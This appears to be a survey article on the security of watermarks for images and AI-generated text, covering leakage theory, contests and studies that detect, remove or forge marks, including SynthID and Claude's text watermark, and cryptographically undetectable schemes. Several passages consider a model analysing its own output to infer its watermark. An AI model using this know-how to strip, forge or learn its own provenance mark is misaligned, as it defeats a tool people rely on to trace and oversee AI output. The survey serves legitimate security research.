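Here θ is a number that depends on the key, such as the brightness that the pattern adds at one pixel, and p(y; θ) is the probability of observing y for that value of θ. I is large when a small change in θ would make the observed data much more or less likely, which means the data contain a lot of information about θ. Like KL divergence, Fisher information adds up over independent observations. After N of them, no unbiased estimate of θ can have a variance smaller than 1/(N·I).

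In the single-pixel example, with normally distributed brightness, I is 1/50², or 0.0004 per image. After 2,500 images the smallest possible standard deviation is exactly one grey level. Plain averaging achieved that, so an observer who looks at that pixel alone can't get a more precise estimate with a more sophisticated method.

KL divergence (D) measures how fast evidence accumulates that a mark is there, and Fisher information (I) measures how fast the mark's details become clear. For a weak mark, the two are related by D ≈ ½·I·θ². For the pixel, D comes to 0.0002 nats per image, the same as for the choice that comes out "yes" 51% of the time. A real pattern covers thousands of pixels, so a whole image gives much more evidence.

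The number of objects an attacker needs depends on what else the attacker has. Cayre and colleagues worked out security levels for attackers who have only marked objects, who also know the messages hidden in them, or who also have the originals. The differences between these levels can be large. Many image watermarks carry a message by adding the pattern for a 1 and subtracting it for a 0. An attacker who knows the messages can correct for the sign and then average. Without the messages, the additions and subtractions cancel, leaving only slightly more variation in the direction of the pattern.

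Suppose a patch has 64 pixels that vary independently, and the pattern has a thousandth of their variance. An attacker who already has a candidate pattern to test gains about 0.032 nats of information from each patch if the message bit is known. If the bit is unknown, the gain is about 0.001 nats, so the attacker needs some thirty times as many patches. An attacker who has the unwatermarked original needs only one patch to find the pattern, apart from its sign. In tests on collections of real images, common methods of the time had a low security level of around a thousand images.

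Pedro Comesaña, Luis Pérez-Freire and Fernando Pérez-González proposed a related theory in the same year. They measured the leak by mutual information, or how much an observation reduces the attacker's uncertainty about the key. This measure suits keys that are strings of bits, for which a "small change in θ" has no clear meaning. It also shows how much uncertainty is left after any number of observations.

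Both theories give the number of observations an attacker needs in principle, but not the effort of using them. *Watermarking security part two* (Cayre, Fontaine and Furon, 2005) treats that effort separately, following a distinction Claude Shannon drew for ciphers. For a text watermark, a few thousand tokens may well contain enough information to identify the key, even though trying every possible key is infeasible.

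However, an attacker may not need the exact key. In *Key Length Estimation of Zero-Bit Watermarking Schemes*, Bas and Furon define a scheme's effective key length by the chance of guessing any key equivalent to the original. If many keys are close enough to work, the scheme is weaker than its key length suggests.

*Bayesian Watermark Attacks* (Shterev and Dunson, 2012) reports that the algorithms that came with the early theories did poorly on real images, in which neighbouring pixels are correlated. Shterev and Dunson built a statistical model that estimated these correlations together with the watermark pattern. It used only marked data, without access to the detector, the message or the originals. In one test with artificial data, the pattern had a thousandth of the variance of the image and appeared in about half of 4,096 small patches. The model recovered much of the message and estimated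 the pattern very accurately, and the faster of its two versions took less than a minute.

Those 4,096 patches, each 8 by 8 pixels, make up a single 512 by 512 image. Watermark designers often repeat a pattern within an image so that it survives cropping, and each repetition gives an observer another look at it. Counting outputs can therefore understate how much an observer has seen. A text watermark applies its key at every token, so a 500-token response contains up to 500 observations, though hardly any of them share the same preceding words.

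### The BOWS-2 contest

Bas and Furon ran a public contest called BOWS-2, for "Break Our Watermarking System", from July 2007 to April 2008. Contestants attacked Broken Arrows, an image watermark that Bas and Furon had designed for the contest. One part of the contest dealt with key reuse, and for it they released 10,000 images marked with the same key.

In 2009 Bas and Andreas Westfeld published two methods that estimated the secret key from the 10,000 images alone and used the estimate to remove the mark from six test images. After removal, the images had a signal-to-noise ratio of between 41.8 and 49 decibels. This corresponds to a typical change of one or two grey levels out of 255, too little for most people to see.

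Broken Arrows was a serious design by specialists who expected attacks, and the result agrees with the theory that enough marked images reveal a fixed key. It doesn't show how few images would have been enough, because 10,000 was just the number the organisers supplied.

### Fixed patterns in generated images

Some of the new image watermarks that came with generative models repeated the old mistake. In *Steganalysis on Digital Watermarking*, Yang, Ci and colleagues (2024) tested ten watermarking methods for images and two for sound. For each method, they estimated what the marked files had in common by comparing the average of many marked files with the average of unmarked ones. They made this comparison both with the unmarked originals of the same files and with unrelated unmarked pictures.

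Five of the image methods add nearly the same pattern whatever the picture shows. After Yang and colleagues removed their estimate of that pattern, the detectors for these methods performed near or below chance. The other five adapt the mark to the picture, and their detectors still scored above 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect. For one of them, HiDDeN, the average difference between marked and original images went to zero as the number of images grew, so there was no common pattern to find. Among the audio methods, AudioSeal's detection rate fell from 100% to about 75%, while the same treatment made the WavMark signal easier to read.

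The most surprising failure was Tree-Ring, which hides a ring-shaped pattern in the random noise from which an image model starts. Its designers thought of the mark as part of the picture's content, and it had survived heavy distortion and even redrawing by another model. But Yang and colleagues found that it left much the same faint ripple in every image. Using an estimate of that ripple to remove the mark cut the detection rate from 100% to 14% or less, with the detector set to allow 1% false alarms. The estimate could also be used to forge the mark. When it was based on about 500 images, no detection threshold could separate forged marks from genuine ones.

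The number of images affected the quality of the result more than whether the removal worked. A watermark estimate from only five images was enough to defeat the Tree-Ring detector, but it also contained traces of those five images and visibly damaged the image it was used on. For most of the methods, a clean result required more than 50 images if the originals were available and more than 100 if they were not. Mixing images with three different Tree-Ring patterns made removal much less effective, even with 5,000 images, but did not prevent it entirely. Changing keys also has drawbacks for the developer.

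The image models in these experiments are now out of date, but *Secure Seed-Based Multi-bit Watermarking for Diffusion Models from First Principles* (Gesny and Giboulot, 2026) studies the same problem with current ones. It looks at watermarks in the seed, the array of random numbers that an image model gradually turns into a picture. A detector can recover an approximation of the seed by running this process in reverse.

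One such scheme, Gaussian Shading, encrypts a message and uses the encrypted bits to set the sign of each number in the seed. Averaged over all keys and messages, the seeds look like ordinary random noise, so the scheme is distortion-free. But Gesny and Giboulot consider a service with one key that gives each user a permanent identifying message, so the signs are the same in every image a user generates. An unlucky user could even be limited to seeds that produce worse images, and averaging over other users would not improve that user's images.

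In this scenario, the attacker knows everything about the system except the key, has collected some of another user's images, and wants to produce new ones that appear to come from that user. The service cannot simply change its key. Someone who finds an image does not know which user it came from, so a service that had used many keys would not know which one to trust when reading the message.

Gesny and Giboulot measure resistance to this attacker by a security ratio, η (eta). If L is the number of random numbers in the seed, the attacker needs

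N = η·L

marked images to estimate the key better than by guessing. The ratio belongs to a scheme and a particular method of estimation together, so the same scheme can have different ratios against different attackers. Dividing by L makes it possible to compare schemes on models with seeds of different sizes.

For Gaussian Shading, η is 1/L, so a single image is enough. The same is true of a scheme based on pseudorandom codes, a cryptographic tool meant to make the mark look like noise. Neither scheme hides where in the seed the encrypted message sits, so an attacker can forge the mark by copying the message, without being able to read it.

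Their own scheme hides the location as well, by means of a secret rotation of the seed. An attacker then has to look for directions in which the marked seeds vary more or less than random numbers should. Against that method of estimation, the ratio is

η = ( (1 − √α·σ) / (1 − σ) )²

where α is the length of the coded message divided by L, and σ is the standard deviation of the marked numbers, which would be 1 without a mark. If the scheme uses the same sign rule as Gaussian Shading, σ is about 0.60. With a coded message half as long as the seed, η is then about 2.1. The image model Sana has seeds of 8,192 numbers at the size they tested, so the attacker would need about 17,000 images where one had been enough before.

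As σ approaches 1, η grows without limit. Gesny and Giboulot found a setting in which σ is exactly 1, so marked seeds vary as much as unmarked ones in every direction. They call this perfect security against the estimator, and in a simulation the marked seeds looked the same as unmarked ones. The claim covers only that kind of estimator, which they consider the attacker's best. With a fixed key and message, marked seeds still occupy only part of the space of possible seeds, and their exact KL divergence from unmarked seeds is infinite. Some other statistic could in principle reveal the difference, though it may be infeasible to compute.

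### The dispute over SynthID for images

Google's image watermark is the most prominent one in use. It belongs to the same family as SynthID-Text, and *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) lists versions for images, video, sound and text. They share a name and a purpose, but the image version works on pixels with a trained neural network (the encoder), so a weakness in it would be little evidence of a weakness in the text version.

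*SynthID-Image* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's watermark for images. Its designers knew the danger of a fixed pattern, so they trained the encoder to make the mark depend on the picture and penalized it if a mark taken from one image would work on another. The same prompt and seed should also give exactly the same marked image every time, because an attacker could compare differently marked versions of one picture. Google says it aims to make attacks by outsiders too expensive to carry out at scale, and it regards protection against a determined attacker with full access to the system as much harder.

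In April 2026 a software developer known as Aloshdenny claimed to have reverse-engineered Google's SynthID watermark from 200 images made with Gemini, without access to Google's systems. Weatherbed (2026) reported the claim for The Verge in *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?* The developer said the method could strip the mark from images or insert it into others, but conceded that it never removed the mark entirely and at best kept the detector from finding it. Google denied the claim, with spokesperson Myriam Khan saying, "It is incorrect to say this tool can systematically remove SynthID watermarks." Weatherbed, who had not tried the tool, concluded that the system did not appear to have been cracked in a way that would let unskilled users add or remove the mark.

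The two accounts could both be true, because a method might sometimes confuse a detector and still be unable to remove marks systematically, as Google says. Neither side gave The Verge a success rate. If the claim that the method works is even partly right, then some part of the pattern stays constant across images despite training meant to prevent this, and 200 images were enough to find it. That would be consistent with the results of Yang and colleagues, who found traces of regular structure in the averages of several adaptive marks that they could not remove.

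The mark has continued to work in ordinary use. Later in 2026 it exposed a fake picture of the American senator Mitch McConnell that had spread as screenshots on several platforms, according to The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. This shows robustness to screenshots, but nobody in that case seems to have tried to remove the mark on purpose. Independent checks should now be easier, since Google fully released its image and video detector to the public on 7 October 2026 (Romero, 2026, *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*). A public detector can also help an attacker. Shterev and Dunson mention a powerful class of attacks that rely on unlimited access to the detector's answers, which the theory of leakage from marked objects does not cover.

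If someone finds a weakness, Google can repair only part of the system. *SynthID-Image* explains that the detector can change at any time, but the encoder determines what the marks look like. Once the encoder is in use, it is hard to make the marks more varied or to prevent outsiders from extracting them, and later versions may inherit the problem because the detector must still recognise old images. Similarly, the developer of a text watermark can change the key for future responses, but text that users have already published under the old key remains available to anyone who collects it, including whoever assembles the next model's training data.

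## How many samples does it take to notice or learn a text watermark?

Text gives an observer less to average than images do, because the same run of words seldom recurs. Researchers have measured how much text an outsider needs, mostly using open models that they watermarked themselves. They have confirmed that a watermark is present with anywhere from 150 to about 10,000 responses. The main experiments on learning a watermark's rules used 10,000 to 30,000 responses and produced only a rough table of those rules.

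### What each kind of watermark gives away

*Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) presents statistical tests for three families of watermark. The tests require only sending prompts and reading the replies, with no access to the model's probabilities, its settings or the watermark detector. The researchers ran the tests on seven open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

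A green-list watermark biases a model's word choices in a way that depends on the last few tokens but not on anything before them. Every model prefers some words to others, so a preference alone doesn't prove there is a watermark, but it would be unusual for an ordinary preference to follow this pattern. To tell the two apart, Gloaguen and colleagues collected 100 responses for each of 90 combinations of earlier and later words, about 9,000 in all.

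A frequency estimated from a hundred responses has a standard error of about five percentage points. This was precise enough because the watermarks were strong. If a green word and a red word start out equally likely, a boost of δ = 2 raises the green word's probability from 50% to 88%, and δ = 4, which some of the tested schemes used, raises it to 98%. A shift from 50% to 51% would be too small to distinguish from sampling error.

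Gloaguen and colleagues counted a mark as found if the p-value was below 0.05, meaning that an unmarked model would give such a strong result less than 5% of the time. The median run found the mark in 54 of the 56 combinations of model and green-list setting, and both exceptions were on the small model Qwen2-7B. Even where the median run succeeded, many individual runs could fail. On Llama 2 13B, with δ = 2 and half the vocabulary green, only 54% of runs found the mark.

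The scheme of Kuditipudi and colleagues has a different weakness, which is too little variety. Two responses to the same prompt that start at the same place in its fixed sequence of numbers are identical, so there can never be more different responses than there are starting places. If there are k starting places, the chance that n responses all miss a particular one is (1 − 1/k)^n. The expected number of different responses is therefore

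R = k(1 − (1 − 1/k)^n)

In 1,000 responses, a model watermarked with a sequence of 256 numbers gives about 251 distinct responses, and one watermarked with a sequence of 2,048 gives about 791. An unmarked model gives nearly 1,000, as long as the responses are long enough.

Gloaguen and colleagues detected the watermark on all seven models, with either of the two sequences, using 1,000 responses of 50 tokens each. They also estimated the sequence's length from the same responses. For the 2,048-number sequence, the estimates on five models ranged from 1,831 to 2,107.

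Unmarked models also repeat themselves, so this test requires a good idea of what unmarked output looks like. Claude 3's responses were so alike that Gloaguen and colleagues had to use 75 tokens instead of 50. On the open models they measured, a little over 200 tokens was enough to make nearly every response different.

Some distortion-free schemes keep a cache of the runs of words they have already marked, and leave the next token unmarked if a run comes up again. An observer can then compare the tokens that follow new runs, which are marked, with those that follow repeated runs, which provide the unmarked reference that steganalysts usually lack.

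For this test, 75 responses of each kind (150 in all) were enough, because these schemes can shift a 50/50 choice by 30 percentage points or more. When the key fully determined the choice, every run succeeded on all seven models. For milder schemes, 56% to 100% of runs succeeded, depending on the model. The test assumes that the observer knows when the software clears its record, which a developer doesn't have to disclose.

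Gloaguen and colleagues estimated the average cost at below $3 for the green-list test, $0.30 for the variety test and $0.10 for the cache test, at OpenAI's GPT-4o prices at the time. The median run of each test was negative on unmarked models and on schemes from the other two families.

They also tested ways a developer might hide the mark. Switching it off for every second query made little difference to the green-list and variety tests on Llama 3 8B, though it weakened the cache test. Leaving a random 5% of tokens unmarked defeated the variety test when the sequence had 2,048 numbers, but not when it had 256.

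Gloaguen and colleagues acknowledge that they have experimental evidence but no theoretical guarantee of how often the tests will find a watermark. The tests also rest on assumptions about how models choose words, which may not hold for every model. All three tests could fail to detect a scheme built on a new idea, and Gloaguen and colleagues name the cryptographers' undetectable schemes as the most likely to be missed.

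### SynthID-Text and the early tests on commercial models

Gloaguen and colleagues had completed the first version of their work before Google published SynthID-Text, so the scheme was a useful trial of tests designed without it. They treated it as a kind of green-list scheme because its tournament also biases word choice according to the preceding tokens. On the open model Gemma-7B, their green-list test detected the watermark easily, with a median p-value over 100 runs that rounded to 0.000.

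With SynthID-Text, the observer had to know exactly how many preceding tokens the key uses, whereas an upper limit was enough for the earlier schemes. Gloaguen and colleagues had a method for finding the exact number, which they had tried on green-list marks. It took another 5,000 queries for the simpler schemes and 50,000 for a reliable answer on one of the more complicated ones.

The same three tests found no watermark in GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini 1.0 Pro, with the lowest of the nine p-values at 0.135. As Desyatirikov points out, no provider had said that any of these models was watermarked, so the results were unsurprising and don't show whether the tests can detect a real commercial watermark. The results are also dated, since all three models are long out of date and Anthropic has since begun to watermark Claude's text.

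Gloaguen and colleagues also failed to detect a watermark in Gemini 1.5 Flash, which they queried through Google's API. This was consistent with Google's statement that only the Gemini website and app used the watermark. The researchers did not test the website because they would have had to collect thousands of responses by hand.

### A single test for eight schemes

An observer who does not know which scheme a developer uses would have to run all three of these tests. In *Can Watermarked LLMs be Identified by Users via Crafted Prompts?*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2024) looked for a trace that every scheme leaves. Their approach relies on a key affecting similar questions in similar ways. If two questions normally get much the same answers, making the same change to the words before each question should shift both sets of answers in the same direction when there is a watermark. Without a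 watermark, there is no reason for the two shifts to agree.

They measured this agreement on nine open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, marked with eight schemes that did not include SynthID-Text. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), one version of the test gave an average of 0.03 for unmarked models, 0.42 for the basic green-list scheme and 0.85 for Aaronson's. In a trial on Llama 2 7B, about 1,000 samples were enough for stable results. But this version could not detect the two schemes that use a fixed sequence. Another version detected all eight schemes but needed at least 10,000 samples.

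Aaronson's scheme is distortion-free, but it was the easiest to detect because, for any single key, the preceding words completely determine the next one, whereas a green-list boost only makes some words more likely. An observer who can get the same preceding words to appear again will see the same next word every time.

Liu and colleagues' statistics are looser than those of Gloaguen and colleagues. Two questions are never perfectly matched, so an unmarked model can score slightly above zero. Liu and colleagues allowed for this by setting their baseline at 0.1, but estimated the random variation from only three repetitions. This hardly matters for their own results, because the gaps between marked and unmarked models were wide, but it would matter for a faint watermark.

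The paper also found that a developer can make a watermark harder to notice by varying the key. The software picks a key at random for each response from a set in which every key has an opposite. Each key disfavours whatever its opposite favours by the same amount, so their effects cancel out on average. With one such pair, the score of the test that needs 1,000 samples dropped from 0.42 to 0.05, no better than on an unmarked model. The test that needs 10,000 samples was more robust. Its score dropped from 0.34 to 0.16 with four pairs, though a variant that had been almost as good on a single key dropped to 0.07.

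Unrelated keys give less protection because, with only a few keys, their effects seldom cancel exactly. Gloaguen and colleagues tested green-list schemes that choose among three keys and still detected the watermark in all three models they tried.

Using several keys makes detection slower and can make it less accurate, since the detector has to try every key. With four pairs, detection took 0.31 seconds per text instead of 0.045. After another model rewrote the texts, the detector's F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.70, compared with 0.84 for a single key. Lengthening a fixed sequence from 420 numbers to 2,048 also made the mark harder to notice, but raised the detection time from 38 to 194 seconds per text.

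### Learning which words the key favours

Jovanović and colleagues reported in 2024 that an attacker who spent less than $50 on responses could forge or remove green-list watermarks with an average success rate of over 80%. In *Beyond A Fixed Seal*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 10,000 marked texts for each of three schemes, including SynthID-Text, to rewrite marked text so that the detectors did little better than guessing.

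The two results show less about SynthID-Text than they seem to. Zhang and colleagues measured the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen marked text a higher score than a randomly chosen unmarked one. This chance is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing. For SynthID-Text, an ordinary automatic paraphraser that used no information about the mark had already lowered it from 1 to between 0.67 and 0.76. Using what the attacker had learned lowered it further, to between 0.44 and 0.55.

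Forging is a better measure of how much of the rules an observer knows, and Zhang and colleagues had poor results forging SynthID-Text. The detector's score for forged text was between 0.63 and 0.73, where a perfect forgery would reach 1. With the detector set to allow 1% false alarms, only 4% to 13% of the forgeries passed as marked, compared with 36% to 48% for the simplest green-list scheme. Zhang and colleagues also concede that their method considerably damages the text's quality.

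The number of texts needed depends on both the method and the watermark. Jovanović and colleagues collected 30,000 responses from open models, but their success had levelled off by about 10,000. They estimated that the full 30,000 would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's prices of the time. Zhang and colleagues used 2,000 texts to forge a green-list mark as well as the older method did with 10,000. These figures are not minimums, and a later method may well need fewer texts.

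Jovanović and colleagues could learn the watermark without unmarked text from the same model. For their main results, they used a different model's output as the reference, and they report that the mismatch made no notable difference. In steganalysis, the error from such a mismatch can be larger than the signal. It probably did little harm here because the watermark's boost is strong, raising the odds of a green word severalfold. With a fainter watermark, the difference between the two models could easily hide the signal.

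Forgery worked better when the learner had the same vocabulary as the marked model. Zhang and colleagues tried to forge a green-list mark that came from Llama 3 8B. When Llama 3 8B also wrote the forgeries, 90% to 93% of them passed the strict detector, compared with 47% or 48% when Qwen2.5-7B wrote them. Different models split text into tokens differently, so some of what an observer learns about one model's tokens does not apply to another's. A model that studied its own output would not have this problem.

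### Why the number of preceding tokens matters more for learning

Each text in Zhang and colleagues' collection had 400 tokens, so 10,000 texts contain 4 million tokens. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and each green list depends on one preceding token, each list is used 80 times on average in those texts. If each list depends on two preceding tokens, at least 99.8% of the lists never appear. With four, which *Watermarking* (2026) gives as the usual number for SynthID-Text, an observer sees practically none of them.

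Real text is much more repetitive than these averages suggest. Phrases such as "one of the" come up often, so an observer can learn the watermark's rules for what follows them. But the observer's table will cover only common phrases, no matter how many texts go into it.

With 30,000 responses, Jovanović and colleagues succeeded in 82% to 96% of attempts to forge a green-list watermark that uses one preceding token. The rate was 54% to 77% for a version that adds up three preceding tokens, so that all three affect the green list, and 81% to 87% for a version that looks at several tokens but lets just one of them decide the list each time. The success of forgery seems to depend on how many tokens jointly determine the green list, not on how far back the software looks.

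Zhang and colleagues instead varied the position of the single token that determined the green list. Their forgeries scored 0.91, 0.86 and 0.89 when that token was one, two and three places back, and 0.61 when it was four places back. Their attack used only the previous three tokens, so the drop at four was probably caused more by that limit than by a shortage of data.

Using more preceding tokens also makes the watermark easier to remove. A paraphraser with no information about the key removed the version that adds up three tokens in 71% to 92% of attempts, compared with 26% to 38% for the version that uses one.

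The number of preceding tokens the key uses matters less for noticing a watermark than for learning it, because the observer only has to show that the rules exist in a few places. The observer can choose those places and return to them hundreds of times. The green-list test of Gloaguen and colleagues used about 9,000 responses whether the key used one preceding token or three.

### The studies side by side

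All the observers in this table worked without the key and without access to a detector. A dash means that no price is available.

| Study | Task | Scheme | Observer's access | Samples | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues | Notice | Green-list | Replies to chosen prompts | About 9,000 responses | Under $3 | Found in 54 of 56 combinations of model and setting |
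| Gloaguen and colleagues | Notice | Fixed sequence | Replies to one repeated prompt | 1,000 responses | Under $0.30 | Found on all seven models |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | Notice | Schemes with a cache | Replies to chosen prompts | 150 responses | Under $0.10 | Found in 56% to 100% of runs |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | Notice | SynthID-Text on an open model | Replies to chosen prompts, number of preceding tokens known | About 9,000 responses | Under $3 | Found in the median run |
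| Liu and colleagues | Notice | Eight schemes | Replies to chosen prompts | 1,000 or 10,000, depending on the version | – | Six or all eight schemes found |
| Desyatirikov | Notice | Claude's own watermark | Replies to chosen prompts | About 2,300 to 7,000 responses per model | – | Probable on four models, absent on one |
| Jovanović and colleagues | Learn | Green-list, several versions | Replies to ordinary prompts | 30,000 responses | $42 (estimate) | Forging and removal succeed over 80% of the time on average |
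| Zhang and colleagues | Learn | Green-list, SynthID-Text and one other | Marked texts, plus unmarked texts for comparison | 10,000 texts | – | Removal nearly complete, forging of SynthID-Text weak |

### From open models to deployed ones

Most of these figures come from small open models, which the researchers watermarked themselves using schemes they knew. In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) warn against treating evidence about a family of watermarks as evidence about a deployed one. Anyone can test the published version of SynthID-Text, but the settings Google and Anthropic use are secret. When Nemecek and colleagues tested the published version on two open models, detection on computer code was close to chance even with the key. An observer without the key would find even less in such text, however many samples they had.

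A watermark's strength can matter more than the number of samples. Desyatirikov ran the green-list test on an open model with SynthID-Text set to different strengths. With two tournament rounds, the test detected the mark in every trial using ten responses for each combination of words, but with one round it mostly failed even at 1,000 responses per combination. The test compares each measurement with the natural variation between sentences, which does not shrink as samples accumulate, so more samples would not have helped. A better test might detect more from the same data.

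Desyatirikov's audit of Claude appears to be the only public test of a text watermark in commercial use, and it shows that results from open models can transfer badly. One redesigned test detected the watermark on the small open model and raised no alarm when the watermark was off. On Claude, it raised an alarm for Fable, which was watermarked, but also for Haiku 4.5, which at the time was not. The wording of the request had changed what the Claude models chose, an effect that testing on the open model alone had not revealed.

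The later version of the test, which produced the before-and-after change on Sonnet 5, also covered two models that Anthropic had watermarked since their release. Sonnet 5.5 met the standard for detection that Desyatirikov had set in advance, after 2,304 responses. Haiku 5.5 did not, because it chose one word most of the time, but a finer measure showed the same pattern as on the other models. Desyatirikov found no sign of a watermark in 5,850 responses from Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic by then listed as marked, and has no explanation for that. A few thousand responses can therefore be enough to detect a watermark in one model but not in another from the same company, even when both apparently have the same kind of watermark.

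Learning more about the mark was harder still. Gloaguen and colleagues needed 5,000 queries to determine exactly how many preceding tokens a simple green-list key used. With about 14,000 further responses from Fable, Desyatirikov could establish only an upper limit of fourteen tokens, and that limit holds only if the pattern is a watermark.

There seems to be no published attempt to learn the rules of a deployed text watermark, and no public test of the watermark used on Gemini's website. Within a week of Anthropic's announcement in August 2026, a GitHub program that was supposed to remove Claude's watermark had more than ten thousand stars (the site's equivalent of bookmarks), but Nemecek and colleagues found no published evidence that it worked. Anthropic has promised a public detection service, which would make it easy to check whether such programs work.

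The experiments on noticing also gave the observer a good deal of freedom. The observer could choose the questions, repeat them in thousands of separate conversations and keep all the answers. A model in ordinary use answers whatever its users ask and does not get to compare the results. The experiments on learning are closer to its situation in one respect, since they used ordinary text. Jovanović and colleagues prompted their models with news articles, and what they learned still worked on creative writing and book reports. But somebody had to collect the 30,000 responses in one place. (A model might also pick up a watermark's habits by training on marked text, without any deliberate analysis.)

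How much an observer gains by pooling responses depends on how the developer assigns keys. The pattern Desyatirikov found was similar on Fable, Sonnet 5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, which is consistent with the models sharing keys. If the pattern is a watermark, Anthropic cannot be using a fresh, independent key for every request, though it could be choosing from a small set. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a developer could also give each customer a separate key, and that no outside test can rule this out. An observer would then learn little about the rules by pooling 10,000 responses to different customers, and would need to collect them from a single customer instead.

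## Can a mark be made impossible to infer, however capable the observer?

The observers in the last section exposed the watermark by recreating the same situation many times, because it pushed the same choice in the same direction each time. Cryptographers have designed watermarks with no repeating pattern that an observer without the key could recognise, so collecting more text does not help. The proofs cover any observer with realistic computing power, however intelligent, but they depend on conditions that working systems have not always met.

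### The undetectability game

Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, define the goal as a game. An observer faces two black boxes. The first always contains the ordinary model. The second contains either the ordinary model again or a version watermarked with a secret random key. The observer may send any prompts to both boxes, choosing each one in the light of earlier answers, and must then say whether the second box is marked. The scheme is undetectable if, for every efficient observer D,

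| Pr[D says "marked" when the second box is marked] − Pr[D says "marked" when it is not] | ≤ negl(λ)

Here λ (lambda) is the security parameter, which in this scheme is the key's length in bits. "Efficient" means that D's running time grows no faster than some polynomial in λ, such as λ³. "Negl" is a negligible amount, which shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in λ as λ grows.

The first box gives the observer a perfect unmarked reference, and only the key is secret. The definition therefore covers a model that examines its own output, even if it knows its unmarked probabilities and how the scheme works.

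*Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of hiding a mark from observers without the key, statistical and computational. The statistical version is the distortion-free property described earlier. In the computational version, marked and unmarked output may differ in distribution, but no efficient observer can tell them apart. Only the computational version is possible for a stream of responses under one short key. Christ, Gunn and Zamir note that a statistical guarantee for several responses would need a very long key made of random values that the software uses only once each.

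### A fresh pattern for every response

The scheme of Christ, Gunn and Zamir works as follows:

1. The software writes each token as a string of bits (17 of them for GPT-4's vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens). From the model's probabilities it works out the chance p that the next bit is a 1.
2. At first it draws each bit at random in the ordinary way and keeps a running total of how surprising the draws were. Each bit adds −log₂ of the probability it had. An even choice adds 1, and a choice that was 99% certain adds about 0.014.
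3. When the total reaches λ, the software stores everything written so far as a label, r, for this response.
4. For every later bit, it feeds the key, the label r and the bit's position into a pseudorandom function, which returns a number u between 0 and 1. It writes a 1 if u is no larger than p, and otherwise a 0.

If u were truly random, step 4 would produce a 1 with probability exactly p, as the unmarked model would.

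Nothing in the text marks where the label ends, so the detector tries every possible opening of the text as r. For each one, it recomputes the numbers u and measures how well they fit the remaining bits, adding ln(1/u) for each 1 and ln(1/(1−u)) for each 0. This requires neither the prompt nor the model. In text unrelated to the key, the average is 1 per bit. In marked text it is 1 + H·ln 2, where H is the entropy of that bit. This is about 1.69 for an even choice and 1.06 for one that was 99% certain.

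The random numbers in this scheme depend on the response's entire opening, which contains λ bits of randomness, rather than on the last few tokens as in Aaronson's. With λ = 128, the probability that any two of a trillion responses share a label is around 10⁻¹⁵. The key still tilts the choice between "grey" and "overcast", but in an unrelated direction in each response, so the tilts cancel when an observer pools many responses. This has the effect of using a new key for every response, without the developer having to record which key it used.

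### Why the proof needs so little

The first step of the proof replaces the pseudorandom function with a truly random one. Every u is then a fresh random number, and the responses have exactly the model's own distribution unless a label repeats, which almost never happens.

Suppose an efficient observer could still recognise the watermark when the software uses the pseudorandom function. Anyone could then use that observer to tell the pseudorandom function from a random one, by running the watermarking software with each and checking whether the observer detects a watermark. Recognising the watermark is therefore at least as hard as breaking the function. Pseudorandom functions exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The existence of one-way functions is the most basic assumption in cryptography, and a general method of recognising such watermarks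 would also threaten ordinary encryption.

Text with too little entropy cannot carry any watermark, including an undetectable one. Christ, Gunn and Zamir prove that if a scheme marks responses containing at most t bits of surprise, an observer can detect it with a number of queries that grows roughly as 2^t. There are at most 2^t such responses, few enough to measure how often each one occurs. For ten-bit answers, that is about a thousand possibilities. Every undetectable scheme must therefore leave short or predictable answers unmarked.

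Longer texts are affected too. Realistic text has only about one bit of entropy per word, according to *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (Christ, Golowich and colleagues, 2025). At that rate, the label takes up more than a hundred words, and those words carry no mark. The detector's threshold is also very cautious: λ standard deviations above the average for unmarked text. With λ = 128 and one bit of entropy per token, the expected score would reach that threshold only once the text was nearly 600,000 tokens long. A threshold of six standard deviations would reduce this to about 1,300 tokens. False alarms would still be rare, but no longer negligible in the cryptographic sense.

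### Codes that look random

The scheme is also fragile. If someone changes one word in the opening, the detector can't reconstruct the label, and without the label it can't find the mark in the rest of the text. Christ, Gunn and Zamir give a second version that starts a new label at intervals, so the detector can recognise a long enough intact excerpt, but edits scattered through the text still destroy the mark.

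Christ and Gunn found a way to make an undetectable mark survive such edits in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024). They start from Kuditipudi and colleagues' idea of using a string of random numbers, called a seed, to steer the choice of words, so that a detector can compare the finished text with the seed. In Christ and Gunn's version, the numbers are bits. The tests in the last section showed that reusing the same numbers makes responses repetitive, and that a larger stock of numbers slows the detector down.

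A pseudorandom code produces a new seed for every response, and all the seeds satisfy the same hidden rules. Each rule in Christ and Gunn's main construction is a parity check, which requires the number of 1s in a few positions to be even after a secret correction. The software generates a seed that satisfies the rules, flips some of its bits at random, and uses the result to steer the text. The seed looks like coin tosses to anyone without the key. The detector recovers an approximate copy of the seed from the text and counts how many rules hold.

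Any particular rule holds half the time in random bits. If each bit of the copy has a chance e of being wrong, a rule covering t positions holds with probability

½ + ½(1−2e)^t

With e = 20%, this is 60.8% for a rule covering three positions but only 50.3% for one covering ten. Editing the text raises e and brings the figure closer to 50%, but the detector can still recognise the mark if it has enough rules to count.

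Short rules survive more damage but are easier to find, so a developer has to trade resistance to editing against stealth. In a seed of 16,384 bits, a computer can search all of the about 7 × 10¹¹ possible sets of three positions, but not the about 10⁴⁸ sets of fourteen.

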